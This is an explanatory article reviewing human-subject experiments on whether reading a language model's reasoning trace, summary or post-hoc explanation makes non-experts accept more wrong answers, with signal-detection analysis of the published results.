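# Does Extended Reasoning Make Fabricated AI Answers More Persuasive to Non-Experts?

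## What would it mean for reasoning to make a wrong answer more persuasive?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text one small piece (a token) at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long stretch of intermediate text before its final answer. In that text it may restate the question, try an approach, check a result and drop an approach that fails. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, the text can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Researchers call it a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Developers train models to produce it because it improves answers to hard problems in mathematics, programming and analysis.

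Improved answers can still be wrong. Language models sometimes produce false statements in the same fluent, confident tone as true ones, a failure researchers call hallucination. Some wrong answers are also fabricated, meaning they present invented facts, sources or steps as real. An answer that cites a nonexistent court case is fabricated, while one with a slip in a physics calculation is just wrong. Most experiments on this subject use ordinary wrong answers, often to exam questions, so their results are only indirect evidence about fabrications.

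A specialist can often catch a wrong answer. A non-expert, such as a patient reading about two drugs or a tenant reading about a notice period, can follow the text but doesn't know enough to tell whether the answer is right. Visible reasoning might help that reader find the mistake, since a bad step is easier to spot than a bad conclusion, or it might make the mistake more convincing. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) suspect the second, because readers meet the familiar language of someone working through a problem and infer that the conclusion must be sound.

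### What readers see in late 2026

Few users of the big commercial products ever see a raw trace. In the Claude app, users can click an expandable "Thinking" section above the response to see a summary, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*. They cannot turn thinking off on the newest Claude models, but they don't have to read the summary. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that a different model writes the summary and that no setting returns the raw text, at least in the version of Claude that Anthropic sells to developers.

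ChatGPT had a billion weekly users in August 2026, by OpenAI's count in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). People on its Free and Go plans get quick answers by default and have to choose "Think" for harder questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. For longer reasoning, ChatGPT typically shows a drop-down that users can choose to expand, as Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) noted in May in *Explaining Too Much?*. In June, according to OpenAI's since-replaced help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a reasoning trace always appeared when users selected Thinking themselves, but it might not appear when ChatGPT switched to Thinking automatically and the reasoning was brief.

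Many people use these models through another company's app, where the reasoning is even less likely to be shown by default. OpenAI sends developers a summary only if they ask for one. Anthropic returns an empty thinking field by default on its newer models. Google's interface returns only the final output unless the developer switches on "thought summaries", according to *Gemini が考えています*, from the Japanese edition of its documentation. Google's *Gemini thinking* defines these as summarized versions of the model's raw thoughts. An app for patients or tenants that runs on one of these services may well show them no reasoning.

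Raw traces are still available mainly in models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Researchers who want to test the effect of a full trace therefore tend to use those models, while most of the public sees only the answer or a summary they have to click to open.

### Three routes from reasoning to belief

The most obvious way for reasoning to persuade readers is for them to see it, as a raw trace or a summary. Researchers can test this by showing comparable groups the same answer with and without the reasoning. Palod and colleagues did this with problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. One group saw only DeepSeek R1's answer, another also saw the full trace, and another saw a summary.

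Reasoning can also reach the reader as a post-hoc explanation, which is an argument for the answer that a model writes after the answer is fixed. A layperson may mistake it for a trace, but a trace is written before the answer. A trace may still not be faithful, meaning that it may not report what actually produced the answer. In the same experiment, Palod and colleagues had a separate model, DeepSeek V3, write post-hoc explanations for R1's answers, so the explanations could not have helped produce those answers. Another group received a dual explanation, with arguments for and against the answer. Ordinary language models can write post-hoc explanations too, so any effect they have is not unique to reasoning models.

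The remaining possibility is that training a model to reason may change how it writes its final answers, making them more orderly, specific or assured even when the reasoning isn't shown. Such training might also lower what researchers call error verifiability, which is how well a justification lets a reader judge whether the answer is right. Because many people see only the answer, this could be the most important possibility.

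It is also the hardest to study. An experiment that compares a trace with a bare answer cannot detect it, because the bare answer usually comes from a reasoning model too. R1 supplied every answer in the study by Palod and colleagues, and GPT-5, another reasoning model, supplied the answers in the answer-only condition of Fernandes and colleagues. A study would have to compare answers from models with and without training to reason, with the right and wrong answers matched. Even then, commercial models are hard to compare, because their developers adjust style for other reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI retuned GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT to give more focused answers with less formatting, and to keep the same tone whether it answers at once or after long thinking. If two products differ in how convincing they sound, the cause may be a similar decision and have little to do with reasoning.

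### Measuring persuasion

Suppose readers see a mix of right and wrong answers and must judge each one "right" or "wrong". Right-answer acceptance, *R*, is the share of right answers they judge right, and wrong-answer acceptance, *W*, is the share of wrong answers they judge right. In the simplest sense, reasoning makes wrong answers more persuasive if *W* is higher with the reasoning than without it.

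A rise in *W* can come about in two ways, however, and they call for different remedies. Readers may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or they may simply have become readier to say "right" to everything. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. It supposes that each answer leaves the reader with some impression of how right it seems. The impressions vary along a bell curve, right answers seem somewhat more right on average, and the reader accepts whatever clears a personal threshold. Discrimination, written *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two bell curves. Acceptance bias, written *c* for "criterion", is the position of the threshold:

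$$d' = z(R) - z(W) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(R) + z(W)\big]$$

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28, and 40% becomes −0.25. A *d′* of zero means that readers accept right and wrong answers at the same rate, so their judgments don't distinguish between the two. A negative *c* means that readers lean towards judging answers "right", a positive *c* means that they lean towards "wrong", and a *c* of zero means that they lean neither way.

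In a hypothetical experiment, an AI gives 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong. One group of readers sees only the answers. A second group sees each answer with a worked solution. A third sees each answer with a reassuring paragraph that praises it but adds nothing anyone could check.

| What readers see (invented figures) | Right answers accepted, of 50 | Wrong answers accepted, of 50 | *d′* | *c* | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
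|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 30 | 20 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 40.0% |
| Worked solution | 45 | 25 | 1.28 | −0.64 | 35.7% |
| Reassuring paragraph | 39 | 30 | 0.52 | −0.51 | 43.5% |

The reassuring paragraph only persuades. Readers accept more answers, both right and wrong, and *d′* hardly changes. The worked solution raises acceptance of right answers far more than acceptance of wrong ones, so *d′* more than doubles and readers judge 70 of the 100 answers correctly, up from 60. Acceptance of wrong answers still rises from 20 to 25, so the worked solution would look harmful if *W* were the only measure. Whether it is a good explanation depends on the consequences of accepting a wrong answer. It probably is for homework, but perhaps not if a wrong answer means a dangerous dose.

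*z* is infinite at 0% and 100%, which is a practical problem when each person makes only a few judgments. In the study by Palod and colleagues, each participant judged four right answers and four wrong ones, so anyone who accepted all four right answers would have an infinite *z(R)*. Researchers therefore have to pool participants or apply a correction, and the resulting *d′* describes the group better than it describes any one reader.

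### Why the AI's error rate matters

The last column of the table is a measure that Palod and colleagues call false trust: of all the answers that readers judged to be right, the share that are actually wrong. It has an obvious appeal, since a user who has just accepted an answer would like to know the chance that it is wrong. But it depends on the AI as well as on the reader. If *e* is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, then

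$$\text{false trust} = \frac{eW}{eW + (1-e)R}$$

If the AI in the invented example got only 10 answers in 100 wrong and the readers stayed exactly the same, false trust would drop to 6.9% for the answer alone, 5.8% for the worked solution and 7.9% for the reassuring paragraph. The gap between the two kinds of explanation would shrink from nearly eight points to about two, even though readers would be no better at judging answers. Palod and colleagues fixed their AI's error rate at 50% because false trust is rare with a nearly perfect AI, so every kind of explanation appears to do well whether or not anyone is evaluating the answers. The higher error rate makes differences easier to see, but it also means that their false trust figures, which run from 40.9% to 47.3%, are not estimates of how often people go wrong with a current product.

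Plain accuracy is also misleading in this setting, because it makes the reassuring paragraph look helpful. When the AI is right 90 times in 100, readers of the bare answers still judge 60 of the 100 correctly. Readers of the reassuring paragraph judge about 74 correctly, although they learned nothing from it. Pushing people to agree with a mostly reliable source improves their overall score, but it also makes them accept more of the source's wrong answers.

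This matters because error rates change. On an internal test of financial, medical and legal prompts, OpenAI found that moving from GPT-5.5 Instant to the newer GPT-5.6 Luna cut the share of responses containing any factual error by about 62%. An answer with one factual error may still be right overall, but suppose the share of wrong answers fell by the same proportion, from 20% to 7.6%. If readers accept 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, false trust (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) would fall from about 14% to about 5% with no change in their judgment. This assumes that both acceptance rates stay the same, which they might not, because people who rarely catch an AI in an error may stop checking.

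False trust can also fall while readers accept just as many wrong answers as before. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, readers who saw only the answer accepted 54.2% of wrong answers, and those who also saw the reasoning trace accepted 54.0%. Yet false trust was 47.3% in the answer-only group and 41.9% in the trace group, because the trace group accepted more of the right answers (75.0% against 60.4%). With 25 people in each group the figures are rough, but false trust would depend on both acceptance rates in the same way in a much larger study. We can therefore tell whether reasoning makes wrong answers more persuasive from the two acceptance rates, but not from false trust alone.

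### Why not just ask people how much they trust it?

Many studies ask people how much they trust an AI, usually on a rating scale. But a general rating lumps right and wrong answers together. Someone who answers "six out of seven" may accept everything the AI says, or may have learned with good reason that it is mostly reliable. Experimenters also can't reward people for an accurate rating, because there is no correct level of trust to compare it with. Judgments of single answers can be marked right or wrong, and Palod and colleagues paid participants 25 cents for each correct one to give them a reason to read carefully.

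People's ratings of an AI's reasoning also don't always match its effect on their behavior. Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the American law school admission test, with an AI to help. Participants who saw a reasoning summary next to the answer reported more trust than those who saw the answer alone, but solved the problems no better. In the study by Palod and colleagues, readers found the trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in only 56.5% of cases, against 83.0% for the one-sided post-hoc explanation, yet they accepted almost as many answers with the trace (64.5%) as with the explanation (66.0%).

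Performance on a task is better evidence than a rating, but it is not the same as acceptance either. Participants in the study by Fernandes and colleagues had to solve the problems themselves, and the AI was wrong on half of them. A person could lose a point by following the AI when it was wrong (overreliance) or by ignoring it when it was right and making their own mistake. A total score does not separate these two errors. Even a clear right or wrong answer in an online study is a judgment with only 25 cents at stake, far less than when someone decides whether to take a pill or sign a lease.

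## Do readers accept more wrong answers when they see the reasoning?

In the most direct test so far, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati found that people accepted just over half of a reasoning model's wrong answers whether or not they saw its reasoning. But that experiment was small, and two much larger ones are more worrying. Fernandes and colleagues found that people trusted an AI more when they saw its reasoning, although they solved no more problems. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, found that people followed an AI's hiring recommendations more often when they saw its reasoning, even when they knew something important that the AI did not. Neither larger experiment measured how many wrong answers people accepted, though we can make a reasonable guess from the hiring experiment's figures.

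### The trace raised acceptance of right answers only

The experiment by Palod and colleagues had five groups of about 25 people. Participants judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers to physics, chemistry and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem themselves.

The texts that accompanied the answers read very differently. For one problem, R1 correctly calculated a definite integral. Its trace runs to several hundred words and includes a symmetry rule, repeated checks that the rule applies, and finally the calculation. The summary and the post-hoc explanation, each limited to 250 words, set out much the same method in a tidy derivation. The dual explanation gives a similar argument for the answer, then lists possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half, none of which R1 had made.

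The table gives both acceptance rates for each group, along with the discrimination (*d′*) and acceptance bias (*c*) calculated from them. A negative *c* means the group leaned towards answering "right".

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Answer and full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
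| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Answer and post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Answer and dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

People who saw only the answer were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the trace, they accepted about 15 more right answers in every hundred and no more wrong ones. This doesn't rule out a persuasive effect. Readers became readier to say "right", but their discrimination also improved, and for wrong answers the two changes cancelled out. If their readiness had changed by the same amount but their discrimination had stayed at 0.16, they would have accepted about 62% of the wrong answers.

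Palod and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion, writing in their abstract that traces and post-hoc explanations both make people accept the AI's answers whether or not the answers are right. That fits the post-hoc explanation, which raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8, but it doesn't fit the trace. They also call the dual explanation the only format that really improved people's ability to tell right from wrong, yet *d′* was slightly higher with the trace, and both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. With the summary, as with the dual explanation, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone.

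Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for the rates. If every judgment is treated as independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the trace's effect on wrong-answer acceptance runs from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 14, so the experiment can't rule out a sizeable harmful effect. The increase in right-answer acceptance looks firmer, with an interval from about 2 to 28 points. The increase of 0.42 in *d′* has a standard error of about 0.26 and could well be due to chance. These ranges are probably too narrow, because one person's eight judgments tend to resemble each other and four of the eight problems were the same for everybody.

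Settling the question would take a much bigger sample. If a trace really raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 58%, an experimenter would need about 600 people in each group, each judging four wrong answers, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

### Giving the case against the answer

Of the five formats, readers accepted wrong answers least often with the dual explanation. Their acceptance rate was 7.3 points lower than with the answer alone. This is promising, but the interval for that difference runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of 7, so the dual explanation may not reduce acceptance.

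Readers of the dual explanation made as many mistakes as readers of the trace, but they accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected more right ones. Given 100 right and 100 wrong answers, readers of the trace would accept 54 wrong ones and reject 25 right ones, while readers of the dual explanation would accept 47 and reject 32. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine should probably prefer the dual explanation, since rejecting a right answer may only lead to a phone call to a pharmacist.

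People who saw dual explanations accepted more right answers than people who saw none. This is a little surprising, because the case against an answer could have made people doubt everything. In the integral problem, it was a generic list of possible slips that could be written about any calculation. Palod and colleagues didn't test this, but perhaps the objections to wrong answers tended to be more specific, so that a reader who couldn't do the physics could still notice which side had the better argument.

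### Readers who could not solve the problem

Those figures include some judgments by people who already knew how to solve the problem. Palod and colleagues looked separately at problems that participants said they could not solve, where they were in the same position as a non-expert reader.

On these problems, people who saw only the answer judged 46.7% of answers correctly, slightly worse than chance. Accuracy was 51.2% with the post-hoc explanation, 56.7% with the dual explanation, 57.0% with the summary and 58.9% with the trace. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was lowest with the trace, at 43.9%, compared with 54.3% for the answer alone. So the people one might expect a trace to fool did best when they saw one, although its lead over the summary and the dual explanation is too small to mean much.

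Of the answers these readers accepted with the post-hoc explanation, 53.6% were wrong, almost the same as with no explanation. The post-hoc explanation helped much more on problems that people thought they might solve with more time. They judged 61.0% of those answers correctly with it, compared with 47.4% with the answer alone, 51.8% with the summary, 61.7% with the trace and 64.0% with the dual explanation. A one-sided argument may mainly help readers who know enough to check parts of it.

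The order was quite different when people said they knew the answer immediately. They judged 80.0% of answers correctly with the answer alone, 79.2% with the summary and 76.9% with the post-hoc explanation, but only 63.6% with the trace and 61.5% with the dual explanation. They had to choose their own answer before they saw R1's, so they already had one to compare it with. A long trace or a list of objections may have led some of them to abandon a sound judgment. But few judgments fell into this category. The 61.5% could be 8 out of 13 or 16 out of 26, so a couple of people changing their minds would change the percentages noticeably.

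### When the reasoning seemed helpful

Palod and colleagues also compared judgments according to whether the reader had found the explanation helpful. In the trace group, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Reader's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) | 55.8% |
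| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) | 66.7% |

The overall acceptance rate of 54% for wrong answers is therefore an average of two different reactions. When readers found the trace helpful, they accepted nearly everything and could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones (*d′* was about 0.20). When they found it unhelpful, they rejected most wrong answers and about half of the right ones, and were better at telling them apart (*d′* was about 0.82).

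Participants rated the trace after they had judged the answer, so a helpful-looking trace may not be what led them to accept wrong answers. Someone who has just decided that the AI is right will be inclined to say that its reasoning made sense. Confusing traces may also be more common when R1 is wrong. Of the traces that readers called unhelpful, 56% led to wrong answers, compared with 45% of those they called helpful. A confusing trace would therefore give readers a weak clue that the answer is wrong.

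Readers' sense of having understood was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Of the 98 answers that people accepted after a trace they found helpful, 43 were wrong. Summaries showed a similar split to traces, with people accepting 77.3% of answers when they found the summary helpful and 25.0% when they didn't. The split was much smaller with dual explanations, at 59.7% and 50.9%. When people found a dual explanation helpful, they judged 64.0% of answers correctly, more than for any other format they found helpful. When a text argues both sides, people who find it helpful are less likely to be simply agreeing with the AI.

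### More trust without better scores

Fernandes and colleagues had a far larger sample and a different task. Participants solved ten law school admission problems with help from an AI that was right on five of them. They had to send it at least one message per problem and could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked.

| | Answer alone | Summary and answer | Full trace, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
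| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Participants | 187 | 189 | 183 |
| Problems solved, of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The two GPT-5 groups offer the cleanest comparison because they differed only in whether people saw a reasoning summary. Before collecting data, Fernandes and colleagues predicted that showing any reasoning would improve scores, but the groups' scores differed by only 0.07 of a problem, which is well within chance. The samples were large enough that a true effect of even half a problem out of ten, in either direction, is unlikely. Trust was about a fifth of a point higher in the summary group, a small but statistically significant difference. That group also spent longer on the study, averaging 59 minutes against 43.

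Total scores could be equal even if people followed the AI's wrong answers more or less often. Fernandes and colleagues don't report scores separately for the problems the AI got wrong, so we can't tell whether this happened.

The full-trace group did worse than both other groups by about 0.7 of a problem, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. This result is much harder to interpret because the group differed in two other ways. Its traces and answers came from gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5's full traces are not available. Fernandes and colleagues chose problems on which the two models scored equally, but one model may still write more confusingly or make more plausible mistakes. The full-trace group also had to read the trace before they could press a button to see the final answer, while the summary group got the summary and answer in a single message.

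The button matters because it allows two explanations of the lower scores. If the answer-only and full-trace groups both solved 4.5 of the five problems that the AI got right, they solved about 1.7 and 1.0 of the other five, respectively, and the full-trace group must have accepted more wrong answers. If both groups instead solved 1.5 of the problems that the AI got wrong, they solved about 4.7 and 4.0 of the rest, and the full-trace group made too little use of the AI's correct answers. That could easily happen if some people never pressed the button, or misjudged from a long trace what the AI would answer.

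Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should, if anything, have helped, since it gave people a chance to think before they saw the AI's choice. Participants rarely mentioned the button, and 35.3% of the full-trace group described using the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% of the summary group. Someone who copied the AI every time would score 5, and the full-trace group's average was the closest to that. Overreliance is therefore a plausible explanation, but people's descriptions of their own habits are weak evidence. About a tenth of the full-trace group also complained that the trace was a burden. One participant found the text too long to read properly, and another asked the chatbot to "dumb it down". Readers who stopped partway may have missed good advice as well as bad.

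People in the full-trace group overestimated their scores by the most because they scored lower but guessed about the same as the answer-only group. They guessed that they had solved 7.91 problems, and the answer-only group guessed 7.92. This is still worrying, since people who do worse without knowing it have no reason to go back and check. Their confidence in individual answers was no better a guide. In all three groups, people were only about five or six points more confident, on a scale of 100, when they were right than when they were wrong.

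Fernandes and colleagues examined whether people's feelings about the AI could explain why they overrated their scores. Both groups that saw reasoning found the AI more interesting and exciting to use, and people who enjoyed it more tended to overrate their scores more. Trust had no clear link with overrating once the analysis accounted for enjoyment. These findings are correlational, though, and people may enjoy the task more because they believe they are doing well.

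### When the reader knows something the AI does not

Chen and colleagues measured something closer to acceptance. Their 752 participants played hiring managers deciding whether to hire each of 40 candidates. They learned from ten past decisions, made their own choice, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final choice. Participants earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. Because they made a choice before seeing the recommendation, their first impression couldn't come from the AI.

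For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same two scores, one for education and one for experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, as if they had met the candidate in person. Chen and colleagues told participants that the AI did not have this score, and designed the task so that it mattered more than either of the other two. People were more accurate than the AI when they had the personality score and less accurate when they didn't.

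| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, participant knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing more, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People sensibly followed the AI less when they had information it lacked. But this drop was smaller among those who saw its reasoning, and they benefited less from the extra information. For example, a tenant might know that their landlord agreed by phone to a shorter notice period. If a chatbot that hasn't been told about the call gives a well-argued but wrong answer, the tenant might still follow it despite having the deciding fact.

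Part of the smaller gain is harmless, because people who saw reasoning did slightly better in the first half and so had less room to improve. They agreed more with the AI, which was more accurate than they were at that stage. But this can't explain the whole difference. With only two choices, each extra agreement adds a correct decision if the recommendation is right and removes one if it is wrong. Brief reasoning raised agreement by 1.3 points in the first half, so it can't have raised accuracy by more than that unless it also made people follow fewer wrong recommendations. Otherwise, since accuracy rose 2.0 points less between the halves with brief reasoning than with none, it must have been at least 0.7 points lower in the second half.

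Yet agreement in the second half was 4.0 points higher. Since accuracy fell by 0.7 points, people must have followed wrong recommendations in about 2.4 more decisions out of every hundred. The same calculation gives 2.8 for extensive reasoning. If the AI was wrong about 30 candidates in a hundred, for example, the share of wrong recommendations that people followed would have risen by eight or nine points. This inference from averages would fail if seeing the reasoning had helped people catch wrong recommendations in the first half, when they had no extra information to catch them with. Still, it is the best evidence from these experiments that reasoning can make people accept more wrong answers.

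Chen and colleagues had a model rewrite Gemini's reasoning before participants read it, so the text was in effect a post-hoc explanation presented as a trace. The longer version had three paragraphs, each giving a different reason for the AI's decision, written in the first person as though the thinking were still going on. The brief version was a single paragraph with one line of reasoning. Neither version had the false starts and second thoughts that a real trace usually contains.

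This makes the result easier to reconcile with that of Palod and colleagues. In their experiment, only readers who saw the post-hoc explanation accepted wrong answers more often than readers who saw the bare answer. The increase of 3.8 points could easily be chance in a group of 25, but it is in the same direction as the hiring experiment's result. Readers of the raw trace may have responded differently because they could see the model struggling, or the difference between the two groups may just be noise.

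The experiments also differ in that Chen and colleagues studied people who had the means to spot a bad recommendation but too often didn't use them, while Palod and colleagues studied people who mostly had no way to solve the problem. A patient or a tenant may be in both positions at once, knowing little about the medicine or the law but a lot about their own case.

### Does a longer text persuade more?

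Chen and colleagues found that people agreed with the AI about equally often after brief and extensive reasoning, whether they had the same information as the AI or more. The result surprised the researchers because psychologists have often found that longer, more elaborate messages are more persuasive. In the example they print, the brief version is about 60 words long, while the extensive one is about 180 and gives two more reasons for the same decision.

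The other two experiments cover a much wider range of lengths, and neither clearly shows that more text leads to more trust. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, trust and confidence in the AI's answers were practically the same with the full trace as with the summary. The two groups used different models, which weakens the comparison. Palod and colleagues avoided that problem by summarizing R1's own traces. Their readers accepted 54.0% of wrong answers with the trace and 51.0% with the summary, a difference far too small to interpret with 25 people in each group. They accepted 75.0% of right answers with the trace and 66.0% with the summary, a larger difference that could also be chance.

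How the reasoning appears may not matter much either. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people simple factual questions with an AI's answer and its reasoning. The group that saw the reasoning at once accepted the AI's answer 89% of the time, compared with 95% for the group that saw it after a short delay and 88% for the group that had to click a button to open it, as in ChatGPT or Claude. The differences were not statistically significant, but each group had only 22 or 23 people, and acceptance was already so high that it had little room to rise. The experiment also had no group without access to the reasoning.

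The newest of these experiments, from September 2026, suggests that people's willingness to rely on an answer depends more on whether it shows steps than on how elaborate the steps are. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them GPT-5's solutions in six formats. People rated how far they would rely on each, from 1 to 5. A direct answer averaged 3.32 and plain step-by-step reasoning averaged 4.04. More structured formats scored lower than the plain steps, at 3.88 for a plan followed by its execution and 3.52 for a problem broken into smaller ones. Every answer rated this way was correct, so the ratings don't show whether people would rely on wrong answers. GPT-5 also wrote the steps because it was prompted to, so they were not its own reasoning trace.

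The thinking a chatbot displays can change how people feel about it even when there is no correct answer. *Watching AI Think* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot about their habits and feelings. The chatbot displayed no thinking, emotionally supportive thinking, or thinking that stressed expertise. What it displayed affected how much people trusted it and how empathetic they found it.

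People who see reasoning tend to trust an AI more and follow it more often, and a short passage seems to be enough. Whether they also accept more wrong answers probably depends on what the passage contains. A tidy argument for the AI's answer gives readers a reason to agree and little to object to, and the hiring experiment suggests that some of them then follow bad advice they knew enough to reject. There is no such evidence yet for raw traces, but only about 25 people have read them in an experiment that counted right and wrong answers separately. None of these experiments varied only the length of a model's trace, so a very long trace could be more persuasive than a short one, or just more tiring to read.

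## When does reading the reasoning expose the error?

In the small experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who couldn't solve a science or mathematics problem were somewhat better at judging DeepSeek R1's answer after reading its trace. Perhaps something in the trace helped them spot wrong answers. An explanation can only do that if it contains something the reader can check and the reader does check it. Experiments with mazes, logic problems, trivia and computer code show that each of these conditions often fails.

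### Checking is easier than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide whether to follow an AI only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. The paper's example is a maze. If an AI only reports that the maze has a way through, a person must either trust it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws its path, the person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. The person then only has to solve the mazes where the AI's path fails, so the two together can do better than either alone, even if the AI is usually worse at mazes than the person.

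This check can show that a path is wrong because it crosses a wall, but not that the maze has no other way through. A small change in the question can also make the same explanation nearly useless. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI is asked which is nearest. A path to the exit it picks shows that someone can get there, but not whether another exit is closer. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the paths to all three exits, though they didn't test this. A tenant who asks for the cheapest way to end a lease has the same problem if the chatbot only explains the option it recommends.

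To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that in 24 of them, the explanation didn't let people verify the AI's recommendation. Most of those explanations showed which parts of the input had influenced the AI most, for instance by highlighting words in a film review. In 21 of the 24, the person and the AI together failed to beat the better of the two working alone. In the other three they succeeded, but they also succeeded when people saw only the AI's recommendation and a confidence score. In all five results where the explanation did let people verify the recommendation, the pair did better than either alone.

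Fok and Weld's classification of the explanations fits the results almost too neatly. They made it after the results were known, and some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they count written reasons for answers to trivia questions as verifiable, but those for answers to logic problems as unverifiable.

Their account explains why a clear and relevant explanation can fail. An AI may give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, leaving the reader nothing to object to, or a bad reason for a right answer, which a reader who spots the flaw may then reject. The reader also needs some knowledge to check the explanation. Everyone can see a line cross a wall, but a patient who reads that two drugs "share a metabolic pathway" usually can't tell whether they do, or whether it matters.

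An explanation doesn't have to be faithful to the AI's reasoning to help a reader check the answer. The reader can follow the path through the maze just as easily if the AI reached its verdict some other way and drew the path afterwards. A post-hoc explanation could therefore help a reader more than an accurate record of the model's reasoning that nobody can check.

### Logic problems and visual puzzles

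*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on two kinds of problem and found very different results. The participants were university students with science, engineering or mathematics backgrounds, and they earned 10 shekels per correct answer.

In the first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by working out a pattern and choosing the missing picture from eight options. They answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing the AI's choice, and finally after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a few lines of text or a heatmap showing which parts of the pictures had influenced the AI. Students got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's choice and 48.8% after the explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66 alone and 3.61 after seeing the AI's choice, and the explanation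 raised it to 3.81 without improving their accuracy.

On puzzles that the AI got wrong, students' accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. So the explanation didn't help students catch the AI's errors, but it didn't lower their accuracy further either. Students had already answered the puzzle twice by then, which may have left them reluctant to change their minds again.

In a second experiment, 100 different students, split into five groups of 20, each attempted ten puzzles. One group worked alone, and the other four had help from an AI that was wrong on four of the ten puzzles. Cohen and colleagues counted how often students rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one. Students who read an explanation did so 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who instead saw the probability that the model gave to each option.

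That gap is less conclusive than it looks. A test across the four groups with AI help fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.055). The two groups also got their advice from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the answers with explanations, and a network trained on this type of puzzle gave the answers with probabilities. One model's wrong answers may simply have been easier to recognize. The recovery rate also doesn't measure how many wrong answers students accepted, since they could reject the AI's choice and then pick another wrong picture. The first version of the paper was titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, but the current version concludes more cautiously that no single kind of help is best for every task.

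In the third experiment, 80 students answered ten questions from the American law school admission test. The advice came from ChatGPT running GPT-5, which was again wrong on four.

| What students saw | Right answers followed | Wrong answers recovered from | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
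| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In this study, the AI's explanations helped students follow more of its right answers and correct more of its wrong ones. Students with explanations also scored higher than the AI's own 60%. Cohen and colleagues had no group answering these questions without AI, so we don't know whether students did better with the AI than they would have alone. Even with the explanations, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

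The improvement in recovery is less certain than the improvement in total scores. Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for both, which is probably a copying mistake. With 80 judgments of wrong answers in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval for the 20-point rise in recovery is 5 to 35 points, and that is probably too narrow.

Explanations may have helped with the law school questions and not the shape puzzles because readers can compare each step of an explanation with a short passage of text. Cohen and colleagues suggest that connecting a verbal explanation to a pattern of shapes takes more effort. This doesn't quite fit Fok and Weld's account, since a rule about the number of shapes in each picture is easy to check by counting. The quality of the explanations may also have mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model than GPT-5, sometimes had trouble counting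 the shapes, so the researchers had to supply the numbers for some puzzles.

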